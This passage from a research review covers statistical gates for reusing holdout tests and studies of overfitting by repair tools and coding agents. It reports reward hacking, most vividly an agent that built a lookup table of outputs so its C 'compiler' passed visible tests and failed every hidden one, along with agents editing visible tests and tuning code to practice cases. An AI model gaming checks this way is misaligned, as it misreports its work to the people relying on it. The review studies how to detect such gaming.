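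In another experiment, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 cases and let through any draft that scored higher on it. With 10,000 holdout cases, REUSE rejected all nine worthless or harmful candidates and accepted 47 good ones. Without the holdout test, the loop wrongly accepted six candidates in ten runs, though the final programs were about as good as those produced with the test.

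REUSE is much better at showing that a revision helped than at showing how much it helped. In the ten further runs with 2,000 cases, the measured gain averaged 6.38 points, but the recorded lower bounds guaranteed only 0.74 of those points.

### A fixed margin and the holdout size it needs

A simpler gate requires the same minimum gain for every revision. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes one in VALVE, a system in which a coding agent builds up written advice for itself. After a task on which some attempts succeed and others fail, the model writes short lessons. VALVE runs the agent with and without the new lessons on the same 50 hidden tasks, three attempts each, and keeps the lessons if the average success rate rises by at least 2 points. Another 100 tasks serve only for evaluation.

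The margin limits the number of acceptances, because a score cannot rise past 100%. If each accepted update must raise the score by at least 2 points, an agent that starts at 60% can have at most 20 accepted updates. This limit holds only if the gate compares each new version with the score recorded at the last acceptance. Rerunning the current version before each comparison would let its score drift downwards and make room for more acceptances.

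To allow for reuse, Li and colleagues count the histories that could end in the k-th acceptance within T decisions, of which there are C(T, k). With probability of at least 1 − δ, the true gain from every accepted update is at least its measured gain minus

b ≤ √(2σ²L/n) + 2ML/(3n), where L = ln(C(T, k) · k(k+1)/δ)

Here σ² is the variance of the difference between the old and new versions on a single task, and M is a number slightly above 1 that reflects how large a difference can be. When the two versions behave alike on most tasks, σ² is small and the bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's. The guarantee assumes that the gate's tasks, the evaluation tasks and the tasks the agent learns from are separate random samples from one source. It also requires that T be fixed in advance and that the upper limit on σ² be valid.

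Solving for n gives a rule for choosing the size of a holdout. To a first approximation, an error of γ requires 2σ²L/γ² tasks. Using a variance of 0.025, estimated from their runs, Li and colleagues calculate these sizes at 95% confidence:

| Tolerance, in points | Tasks for a gate with up to 7 acceptances | Tasks for a separate evaluation of 8 versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 396 | 787 |
| 5 | 239 | 157 |
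| 10 | 136 | 51 |

The gate's tolerance is the largest true loss that could go undetected in an accepted update. The separate evaluation's tolerance is how much the true fall from the best version to the final one could exceed the measured fall. The gate's figures assume that each accepted update gained 5.8 points on the hidden tasks, which was typical for the weakest accepted update in a run. If an update only just cleared the 2-point margin, a 5-point tolerance would need about 480 tasks instead of 239. The figures also assume 60 gate decisions, but the actual runs averaged 61.5 and one reached 85.

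VALVE's own 50-task gate is smaller than any size in the table. Under the same assumptions, the formula guarantees only that the gate's seventh accepted update did not lower the true success rate by more than about 27 points. The tasks in the separate 100-task evaluation never influenced the search, so its measured gain of 17.2 points implies a true gain of at least 12.4 points.

The gate nevertheless worked well in practice. Li and colleagues ran three language models on four software repositories, with about 1,000 tasks in each. The average success rate rose from 63.9% to 78.9% with the gate and to 64.9% without it. Proposed updates lowered the score on the gate's tasks by 0.6 points on average, so accepting all of them would be expected to do harm. For one model on one repository, the final success rate was 80.0% with no gate, 85.0% with 10 hidden tasks, 92.0% with 30 and 92.3% with 50.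 Runs averaged 122 hours of computing time with the gate and 51 without it.

A gate can therefore filter out many bad updates even if it is too small to guarantee much about any single one. However, its score isn't reliable evidence of how good the final agent is.

### New fixtures for every candidate

A tester with enough cases can avoid reusing any. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes freezing each candidate before drawing the cases used to test it. Earlier results may shape the candidate in any way, since the new cases are independent of them. After deciding whether to adopt the candidate, the tester can show the reviser the used cases, as long as the next candidate is tested on new ones.

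Lonkar also allows for a scorer that makes mistakes, such as a language model grading another model's answers. One sample of n cases measures how much better the candidate scores than the current version, on average d̄. A second sample of m cases compares the everyday scorer with a trusted reference, such as a human panel, and measures how far the scorer exaggerates the improvement, on average w̄. The lower bound on the true improvement is

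d̄ − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w̄ − √(8 ln(1/c)/m)

where e and c are the error allowances for the two samples. For the j-th candidate and R measures of quality, both equal 3α/(π²j²R), so the total over any number of candidates stays below α. The candidate passes if this bound exceeds a preset minimum on at least one main objective and shows no more than a tolerated loss on each protected ability. It must also satisfy fixed requirements, such as limits on which tools it may use, and then succeed in a restricted trial deployment.

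Each revision's protected abilities are compared with those of a fixed reference version, because small permitted losses can add up. If each revision could lose 1 point from the one before, twenty revisions could lose 20 points. Replacing the reference requires a separate test, and the permitted losses then add up visibly from one reference to the next.

The required samples are very large. For a candidate that exceeds the required improvement by 10 points, with three measures, Lonkar calculates that 84,564 cases per measure are enough for the first candidate and 231,929 for the hundredth. Four-fifths of these cases go to checking the scorer. If executable tests give trustworthy verdicts, the tester can skip that check, and the same formula gives about 4,200 fixtures for the first candidate and 11,600 for the hundredth. Even then, testing 100 candidates would use up about a million fixtures.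 These sizes come from conservative bounds, and a method that accounted for the small variance between similar versions would need fewer fixtures.

Lonkar tested the rule only on simulated numbers, not on an actual agent. When the scorer overstated improvements by 25 points, a gate that did not correct for this accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the corrected gate accepted none. But with 5,000 cases per sample, the corrected gate failed to accept between a quarter and a half of the good candidates. It also accepted harmful candidates in every campaign when the second sample understated the scorer's bias, so using fresh cases does not protect against checking the scorer on the wrong kind of case.

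### Limiting what the program can become

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, propose accepting a revision only if it passes two gates. First, it must beat the current version on validation data by a margin, which guards against small gains due to chance. Second, the revised system's capacity, roughly the number of different patterns of answers it could be made to fit, must stay below a cap, which keeps the system from becoming flexible enough to memorize the holdout.

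The cap works by counting possible programs instead of possible histories. If the reviser may change only 20 on-or-off settings, there are about a million possible versions, and the 95% bound with 200 fixtures is 21 points, regardless of how many queries the reviser makes or how detailed the replies are. Free-form code is much harder to cap, because just 20 freely chosen characters allow about 2¹⁴⁰ versions, which raises the bound to 50 points. The rule therefore suits a fixed menu of settings better than a program that an agent can rewrite freely.

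### What each rule costs

Suppose a tester makes 100 decisions about the invoice program and then wants to know the final version's pass rate to within 10 points, with 95% confidence. A version chosen without any use of the holdout would need 185 fixtures. The different rules need these numbers:

| Rule | Fixtures needed | What else the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, at most five acceptances | 1,100 | Any further improvements |
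| Ladder with 5-point steps | 2,800 | News of smaller improvements |
| Accept or reject, no limit | 3,650 | Detailed feedback |
| New fixtures for every version | 18,500 | A steady supply of new cases |
| Thresholdout with a budget of five | 6.9 million | Exact scores |

Thresholdout's figure comes from its published proof and covers every reply, while the other figures cover only the final version. This explains little of the gap between the figures, because covering every version would add only a few hundred fixtures to each of the reused holdouts.

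REUSE and VALVE's gate instead test whether each accepted revision helped. They can do this with fewer fixtures when successive versions give different results on only a few of them, but they reject real improvements that are too small to prove. For a team repairing one rare date format at a time, that could be most of its useful work.

With only 200 fixtures, the simplest protection is to use the holdout less often. If visible tests screen out all but ten revisions and the gate accepts at most three of those, the error bound for the final version is 15 points. The team could instead use 100 fixtures for the gate and keep the other 100 as a final test set. The bound would then be 13.6 points no matter how many revisions the gate checked, but a gate with 100 fixtures will keep or reject the wrong revisions more often.

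## Experiments on repairs to existing code

An automated repair tool receives a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It searches for a *patch*, a set of edits that makes every test pass. The tests guide the search, so a patch can pass them without fixing the bug. Researchers measured this overfitting in repair tools a decade before language models did most of the repairing.

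### Two test suites for student programs

For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses code to find inputs that exercise every branch.

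The researchers gave the instructor's tests to two repair tools and kept the KLEE tests as a holdout. GenProg copies, deletes and recombines parts of the program's own code and favours variants that pass more tests. TrpAutoRepair tries random single edits. Each tool found patches that passed all the instructor's tests for more than half of the programs, but the median patch from either tool passed only 75% of the holdout tests. When a program already passed most of the instructor's tests, repair was more likely to lower its holdout score than to raise it.

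One student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. For this example the suites swapped roles, so the KLEE tests were visible and the instructor's tests were hidden. The student's version passed five of six visible tests and six of seven hidden ones. GenProg added a rule that often returns the third number when the second is smaller than the first. Only one visible test has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. The patched program passed all six visible tests, but it returned 8 instead of 6 as the median of 6, 2 and 8. The number of hidden tests it passed fell from six to five.

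Patches overfitted more when the tools were given fewer tests, and when they were given the KLEE tests rather than the instructor's. Trimming patches to the smallest set of edits made no difference, and taking a majority vote among several patches helped very little. The students' own repairs overfitted about as much as the tools' did, although the students were told only how many of the instructor's tests passed. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) tried another remedy, adding automatically generated visible tests, on 224 Java bugs. The extra tests changed the patches but rarely made a wrong one correct.

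### Model-written tests for real issues

Tests were GenProg's only source of information about a program's purpose. A language model can also read a description of the bug, which gives it a better chance of writing a general repair. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined whether such models still overfit on 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source Python projects. It used the project developers' tests as the holdout.

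For each issue, a system called Agentless wrote an initial patch. A separate system, e-Otter++, read the issue and wrote the visible test, which was supposed to fail on the old code and pass once the issue was resolved. The researchers ran everything with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and again with GPT-4o. If the initial patch did not pass, it entered a revision loop of up to 15 rounds:

1. The loop runs the visible test on the old code and on the patched code.
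2. It stops if the test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code.
3. Otherwise, the model reads the results and chooses whether to change the patch or the test.
4. The model makes the change, and the loop keeps it if a score rises. The score gives equal weight to failing on the old code, passing on the patched code, and the share of changed lines that the test executes.

The overfitting rate below is the share of patches passing the visible test that failed the holdout.

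| Model | Stage | Passed visible test | Of these, failed holdout | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

With Claude, the loop produced 22 more patches that passed the visible test. The totals above imply that 14 of these failed the holdout, but in a closer breakdown Ahmed and colleagues count 15 failures and seven apparently solved issues. One of the seven had already passed the holdout before revision, and the loop broke two patches that had been correct, so the net gain was four issues out of 449.

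Revision raised the overfitting rate but also slightly improved the holdout result. The improvement could be due to chance, because if each of the eight changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, six or more would have been gains about 14% of the time.

One overfitted patch was for a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, that sometimes turned a pair of quotation marks representing an empty string into a single mark. The model rewrote its initial patch to call a text-replacement function three times, which passed the visible test but did not fix the bug in general. Other patches used private methods to pass a test, which Ahmed and colleagues consider a security risk.

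### Hiding the visible test and revealing the hidden ones

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to reduce overfitting by giving the model less information. In one version of the loop, they withheld the test but still gave the model diagnostic details, such as the line that probably caused the failure. In another, they told it only that the test had not yet passed.

| What the model saw | Claude: newly passed visible test | Of these, failed holdout | GPT-4o: newly passed visible test | Of these, failed holdout |
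|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and details | 22 | 15 | 22 | 13 |
| Details only | 18 | 13 | 17 | 12 |
| Only that the test had not passed | 14 | 8 | 16 | 11 |

When the model received less information, fewer patches passed the visible test, but more than half of the passing patches still failed the holdout. The samples are too small to show which version overfitted least. A model that is told only whether a patch passed or failed can still try different patches until one passes, just as the majority-vote attack needed only one bit per query.

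Ahmed and colleagues also measured how much the models would benefit from better tests. They revealed SWE-bench's developer-written reproduction tests, which check the reported problem, and hid its regression tests, which check that other behaviour still works. Of the patches that passed the revealed tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke other behaviour. With the revealed tests, Claude solved 14 more issues than it had before revision, compared with four more when it used model-written tests. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the developers' tests, because the tests Claude used for revision also counted towards its final score.

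Both models are now old, all the projects are in Python, and the main result about revision comes from 22 patches per model. A more serious problem is that the study does not separate bad patches from bad tests. With Claude, only 63% of issues got a test from e-Otter++ that failed on the old code and passed on the developers' own fix. When a test requires the wrong behaviour, a correct patch fails it, and a model that revises its patch to pass the test will end up with an incorrect one. Claude also changed the visible test in four of its 22 successes.

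Holdout tests can also miss wrong patches. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) examined repairs by Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-5 and found that overfitted patches were common and could pass the developers' tests.

### Wrong patches that nobody tuned

The 21.8% overfitting rate comes from patches written before the revision loop began. In repair research, including *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), "overfitting" means that a patch passes the available tests but is still wrong, whether or not anyone tuned it to those tests. Weak tests alone can therefore produce a high rate.

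In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write many independent solutions to short programming tasks, without revising them, and kept the first one that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests. They then ran that solution on a much larger hidden test suite. One function was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

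Suppose each attempt at a task has a probability c of being correct and a probability f of being wrong but passing the visible tests. If sampling continues until something passes, the accepted solution is correct with probability

c / (c + f)

More attempts do not improve this figure, and they can make the overall results worse because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an easy task might have c = 80% and f = 2%, and a hard one c = 2% and f = 8%. With one attempt at each, about 11% of the accepted solutions would be wrong. With unlimited attempts, both tasks would always end with an accepted solution, and 41% of those solutions would be wrong, mostly on the hard task.

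Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where the share of wrong solutions rose with the number of attempts. If the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined this way, even with free computing. Weaker models also produced more wrong solutions that passed, so some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts.

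Of Claude's initial patches, 22% failed the holdout, compared with about two-thirds of the 22 patches that passed the loop's tests after revision. This difference is hard to interpret because only issues whose initial patch had not passed entered the loop, and those issues were probably harder or had worse tests. Some of the increase would be expected even if the model never tuned a patch to a test.

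### How often generated tests are wrong

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of generated tests separately from the quality of patches. Twelve configurations of coding agents wrote tests for 619 issues, and the researchers ran these tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already labelled correct or incorrect.

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 89% of the incorrect patches, the highest rate, but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests rejected 86% and accepted 67%. GPT-5.6-sol's tests detected the bug and classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of issues, and no other configuration did better. The benchmark excludes issues for which most agents easily write a working test, so these figures probably understate how well the tests do on ordinary issues.

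One test was for Caddy, a web server that failed to start when a setting listed several addresses. A correct patch failed the test because it did not produce an error when the setting was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests required one. A repair agent would have had to change a correct patch to pass this test.

Error rates like these can produce a lot of apparent overfitting without any tuning. Suppose a test accepts 50% of correct patches and 11% of wrong ones. If half of all patches are correct, 18% of those that pass will be wrong, but if only a tenth are correct, 66% will be. Overfitting rates like those in Ahmed and colleagues' study could therefore come largely from imperfect tests and harder issues, although the Astropy patch looks like tuning.

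### Changing the tests while keeping the repairer fixed

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how the quality of visible tests affects repair. One agent wrote a test from the issue without seeing any patch. If the test failed on the buggy code, the system froze the test. A second agent then had up to five rounds to revise its patch, seeing the test's output but not its source code. The final patch was evaluated with the benchmark's official tests.

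The table gives the percentage of issues solved, averaged over three repair runs. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark than Verified.

| Repairer and benchmark | No test | Qwen's tests | GPT-5.6's tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, Verified | 61.2 | 57.3 | 65.3 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6, Verified | 81.5 | – | 85.7 | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6, Pro | 61.6 | – | 62.3 | 73.4 |

Qwen fixed about 20 fewer of the benchmark's 500 issues when it used its own tests. Only 22% of those tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference fix, compared with 88% of GPT-5.6's. After Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen model to write tests, 62% of its tests met this standard, and they raised the original repairer's score from 61.2% to 64.1%. The repairer was the same each time, so the difference came from the tests.

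Good feedback can lead to a general repair. In one issue from Django, a web framework, the initial patch was supposed to check an argument's type but skipped the check when the argument was an empty list. The generated test exposed this, and the agent changed the condition so that only a missing argument skipped the check.

On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6's tests improved results by less than a point, while the developers' tests improved them by nearly 12. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated tests were too narrow. The median Pro issue has three official tests that fail before the repair and must pass after it, compared with one on Verified, but each set of generated tests focused on a single behaviour. As in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, the developers' tests were used both for feedback and in the final score, which partly explains the size of their advantage.

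### Correct tests that miss the fault

A test can check for exactly the right result and still miss the input on which a repair fails. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that needed repair after an upgrade of Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript) or the database SQLite. For example, after one upgrade, Python's sum function returned a more accurate total that no longer matched the totals stored in a ledger. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old version, so they did not depend on a model's guess about the right answer.

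In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues built and ran every possible repair from a menu of code fragments. A gate that used only typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note for the upgrade, cut this to 6.5%, and the gate still rejected only 1% of correct repairs. The exact figures depend on the menu. When the researchers added wrong repairs designed to match the old outputs on typical inputs, the gate accepted about 17% of them.

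Models also wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs were much harder to catch than gpt-oss-20b's. Among wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input, the additional input cut the share accepted from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna and from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b. The GPT-5.6-luna figures are less precise because it wrote few wrong programs.

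## Experiments on whole programs built over many steps

A repair changes a few lines of a program that mostly works, but an agent that writes a whole program must also make its parts work together, and tests of the separate parts may not show whether they do. SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published in May 2026, measures the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests in such projects. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

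### Features tested alone and together

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, starter code with unfinished functions, and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. The hidden tests, an average of 93 per task, combine features as a real user might. The agent learns from the specification to expect such combinations, and the reference solution passes every test.

One task is to build an SQL database, which stores tables and answers queries about them. The visible tests check separately whether it can join two tables (JOIN), group rows (GROUP BY) and drop groups that fail a condition (HAVING). A hidden test may combine all three, for example by joining a table of employees to a table of departments, grouping the employees by department name, and keeping only the departments with a high average salary. One agent wrote separate code for each feature. Its grouping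 code could not find columns that came from a join, so queries like this one failed. The database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones.

Visible tests can't cover every combination of features because there are too many. Twenty features need only 20 single-feature tests, but they form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A database with one shared record of all the columns available to a query would handle many of these combinations at once, but an agent can pass all the single-feature tests without building that shared record.

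In SpecBench, a coding agent writes the code and an outer search program decides which version the agent works on next. Zhao and colleagues tried three search strategies:

- *Linear* has the agent revise the latest version at every step, and returns the last one.
- *Autoresearch* also revises one version after another, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- *AIDE*, which several of the same researchers developed, grows a tree of versions. At each step it picks a promising one and has the agent draft, debug or improve a program.

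### High visible scores and uneven hidden ones

The researchers made about 2,000 runs with three coding agents: Codex, using GPT-5.2-Codex; Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6; and OpenCode, using several other models. Most combinations of agent and search strategy scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were lower and varied much more. The gap between visible and hidden scores was roughly 43 to 48 points for Claude Code with every strategy. No strategy was reliably better than the others. Codex got its best hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

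Models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest model had one. Strong and weak models had almost the same scores on the visible tests, so a team that relied on those tests could switch to a much weaker model without noticing that its software had become worse.

More search did not close the gap either. At each step, Zhao and colleagues measured the average gap in the middle half of the runs and the gap's 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds. The average never reached zero, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in later steps. The 90th percentile stayed high and often rose. With Autoresearch, the average was flatter. A widening gap does not by itself mean that the programs were getting worse.

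The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution, or about 50 points from the JSON reader to the operating-system kernel. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. But program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of connections between features, which grows much faster than the number of features. Two other differences between small and large tasks could contribute. The small tasks have about one visible test for every 100 lines of the reference solution, while the large ones have about one for every 850. An agent can therefore pass all the visible tests for a large task after building a much smaller share of the program. The time limits also did not increase with task size. Each step lasted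 at most ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and the search typically ended within two to four hours, so an agent writing an operating-system kernel had far less time per feature than one writing a JSON reader.

### The memorised compiler

The clearest case of overfitting came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. During an AIDE search, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones.

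Later in the same search, Codex found a way to avoid compiling anything. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored their outputs in a table of about 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" looked up each program it received in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

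The agent came up with the table, and AIDE's search rule chose it over the genuine compiler because the table had the higher visible score. Comparing holdout scores before and after the change would have shown a loss of 43 points, so even a crude gate on the holdout would have rejected it.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Zhao and colleagues inspected examples by hand and sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that failed on unusual cases, and deliberate exploits. The other two kinds of failure were much more common than exploits. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs whose features worked only in isolation.

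### Showing the agent combined features

If agents fail to connect features because no visible test requires it, adding tests that do should help. Zhao and colleagues compared three visible suites. One had only the original single-feature tests, another added some tests of combined features, and the third added ones about as difficult as those in the hidden suite. The hidden tests stayed the same.

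Adding combination tests cut the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent working on the compiler struggled to satisfy a larger set of tests with conflicting requirements for closely connected code. The gap barely changed on several other tasks, which they take as a sign that the combinations were hard to build even when the agent could see what was required.

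The SQL result is imprecise because that task has only 11 hidden tests. Each test is worth about 9 points, so the 26-point improvement equals about three tests.

The gap is also an awkward measure for this experiment, because harder visible tests can lower the visible score without any change in the program. The database described earlier scored 100% on single features and 35% on combinations. If half the visible tests were combinations, it might score about 67% on them, and its gap would fall from 65 points to about 32 with the same code. If the reported visible scores include the added tests, this may explain some of the SQL improvement. The change in the hidden score would be a better measure. Harder visible tests should have narrowed the compiler's gap, but it widened, so the compiler's hidden score probably fell.

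### Faster kernels and better contest programs

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the same researchers had already studied agents that try to improve a program's speed or score. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 for 100 steps per task, with three runs of each task in every condition. A tree search chose among versions of the program based on their visible results.

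One set of 43 tasks came from Kernel-Bench, in which agents speed up GPU kernels. These are small programs that carry out a single operation on a graphics processor, such as one step in a neural network. The visible score was the kernel's speed when run alone. For the hidden score, the researchers put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained.

The other ten tasks came from *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), a collection of contest problems that have no known perfect solution, such as choosing delivery requests and planning a short route that serves them. Programs get a score for the quality of their answers instead of a pass or fail. For these ten tasks, the agents saw scores on a limited set of inputs, and the researchers used the full hidden set for the final evaluation.

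The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if the visible result improved on the starting program and the hidden result did not. This happened in 73.8% of optimisations on Kernel-Bench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench. On Kernel-Bench, the gap between visible and hidden success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 of the search to 57.8 at step 100. The researchers suggest that agents found most of the real improvements early, and later found mainly changes that helped only the visible score.

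They then had the agent review the history of its own edits and scores and judge whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If it found a problem, its criticism went into the prompts for later edits. The table gives the percentage of optimisations that counted as reward hacking, averaged over the three models.

| When the model reviewed its work | Kernel-Bench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5 | 44.1 |
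| After each step with 10% probability | 81.6 | 39.8 |
| After each step with 15% probability | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| After each step with 20% probability | 79.9 | 53.6 |
| After each new best visible score | 59.1 | 64.8 |

On Kernel-Bench, a 15% chance of review reduced the rate by 17 points, but chances of 10% and 20% did not help. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting should work, so the reduction may be partly luck. Reviewing every new best score gave the lowest rate on Kernel-Bench and the highest on ALE-Bench. With only ten ALE-Bench problems, a 20-point difference is two problems, so these rates are also uncertain. The search still chose versions by their visible scores, whatever the reviews found.

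### What else can produce a gap

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking because the hidden tests add no new requirement. That reasoning shows that a program with a gap fails to meet the specification, but not that reward hacking caused the failure. An honest programmer who finished the separate features but ran out of time to connect them would leave the same gap.

A gap of zero does not prove honest work either. On the C compiler task, gaps in AIDE runs ranged from zero to 99 points, and the runs with no gap produced compilers that did not work. A compiler that fails every test has no gap, so it rates better on this measure than the genuine compiler that scored 53% and 43%.

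The reference solutions also do not show that the two suites are equally difficult, because a perfect program scores 100% on both, however much harder the hidden tests are. An imperfect program that nobody tuned to the visible tests provides better evidence of relative difficulty. Claude's C Compiler, which its developer built without using SpecBench, had a gap of 14.5 points on the compiler task, compared with a median of 55 for the AIDE runs. Harder tests therefore probably explain only part of the gaps in the AIDE runs, but unfinished work could explain much of the rest.

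The compiler task's hidden tests also go beyond combinations of visible features. Of the 299 hidden tests, 61 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but rejected nothing would fail those 61 and score about 80%. This would be a real fault, because the C language requires compilers to detect such errors, but it would not show that the agent had exploited the visible tests.

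Kernel-Bench has a similar problem, because its visible and hidden scores measure different things. Suppose a kernel takes up a share s of the total training time and an agent makes it k times faster. The whole program then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If a kernel takes 2% of the training time, doubling its speed makes the whole program only about 1% faster. A small timing error could hide that improvement, and the study would then wrongly count the kernel as reward hacking. How often this happened depends on how much of the training time each kernel used and how noisy the measurements were.

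The study also counted a kernel as reward hacking if its hidden evaluation failed. Some of these failures may have come from real exploits, such as speeding up a kernel by turning off calculations that a model needs for learning. Others may have come from kernels that worked alone but not in the larger program. Both matter to someone who wants faster training, but only the exploits are reward hacking in the usual sense. The 73.8% rate therefore shows that a kernel's speed in isolation was a poor guide to training speed, but it doesn't measure how often agents cheated.

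Researchers can also look for cheating directly. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) distinguishes SpecBench's gap, which is a difference between test results, from direct observation of an agent hard-coding answers or altering tests. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating directly on 20 long tasks, such as building a C compiler or a clone of the messaging service Slack. With help from a language model, they examined the full record of each of 1,300 runs and found that the agent attempted to exploit the tests or the environment in 13.8% of them.

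Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) on their engineering benchmark. The two audits used different tasks and definitions of an exploit, so their rates are not directly comparable. But deliberate exploits were far too rare in Cole and colleagues' study to account for its average gap of 18 points.

### Results that harder tests do not explain

Several of these findings hold even if the hidden tests are harder. The memorised compiler is the simplest example. Its code shows how it worked, and it failed every hidden test, while the genuine compiler from the same run passed 43% of them.

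The ALE-Bench result is also fairly strong evidence of overfitting. Imajuku and colleagues describe contests in which participants can test their programs on inputs from a case generator, and the final ranking uses hidden inputs for the same problem. Zhao and colleagues describe the difference between the visible and hidden tests for ALE-Bench as a limited set of inputs against the full set, and they explain failures to improve as overfitting to the limited set. For example, a delivery program might plan better routes only for the visible inputs. They also say that the hidden tasks in their study as a whole are more complex than the visible ones, but they don't describe the ALE-Bench difference that way. The 46.8% figure is rough because it comes from ten problems, and chance differences between inputs would account for some of it.

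Cole and colleagues provide newer evidence on how much the choice of hidden cases matters. Their 14 models include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, and they grouped 21 tasks by how the provided cases related to the hidden ones:

| Relation of provided cases to hidden cases | Average gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Drawn in the same way | 10.6 |
| Provided with their answers | 20.9 |
| Different by design | 23.8 |

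In five of the nine tasks whose visible and hidden cases were drawn similarly, the gap was at most 3.1 points. On these tasks, agents could work with the visible cases for hours and still score almost as well on new ones. Much of the overall 18-point gap therefore depends on what the benchmark's designers chose to provide and hide.

But some gaps were large even when the practice and hidden cases were drawn the same way. The average gap was 25 points on a task that asked agents to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. An analysis of eight attempts by GPT-6.1 Sol found that the model had mainly written shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of making the whole language faster, and had measured speed only on those programs. This is overfitting, although it involved no attempt to deceive anyone.

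Cole and colleagues also used existing designs to separate difficulty from overfitting. In one task, agents wrote a procedure for designing cheaper concrete buildings. The gap was about 11 points larger for the agents' designs than for the best-known designs of the same buildings. About half of this difference was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden cases. The remaining 5 points or so might come from overfitting, but this estimate is imprecise, since the uncertainty range for the 11-point difference runs from 2 to 19.

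Another useful check is to compare models on the same two sets of cases. Gemini 4 Argon had an average gap of 35 points, about twice the median for the other models. When agents had to reconstruct machine parts from drawings, Argon ranked first on the example parts and seventh on the hidden ones. Its best attempt reproduced two example parts exactly but scored 0.14 and 0 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds. Harder hidden parts would lower every model's score, but they would not easily explain Argon's fall from first to seventh. Cole and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for passing visible tests during training could cause this pattern, but they have not tested this.

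Even so, visible scores helped to choose among finished attempts. When Cole and colleagues picked the attempt with the best visible score out of eight, its hidden score averaged 6.4 points higher than that of a randomly chosen attempt. Picking by hidden score would have gained about 12 points. The benefit was smaller on tasks with larger gaps. In the software tasks, where one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases, choosing by visible score achieved only about a third of the possible gain.

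Visible scores were much less reliable at detecting harm from further revision. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol another hour to improve finished solutions to a task of rearranging a program to use less memory at startup. They scored the old and new versions on the same hidden cases, and the scoring for this task was exact. With an ordinary instruction to improve the program, 34 of the 96 runs made it worse. In 28 of those 34, the visible score stayed the same or rose.

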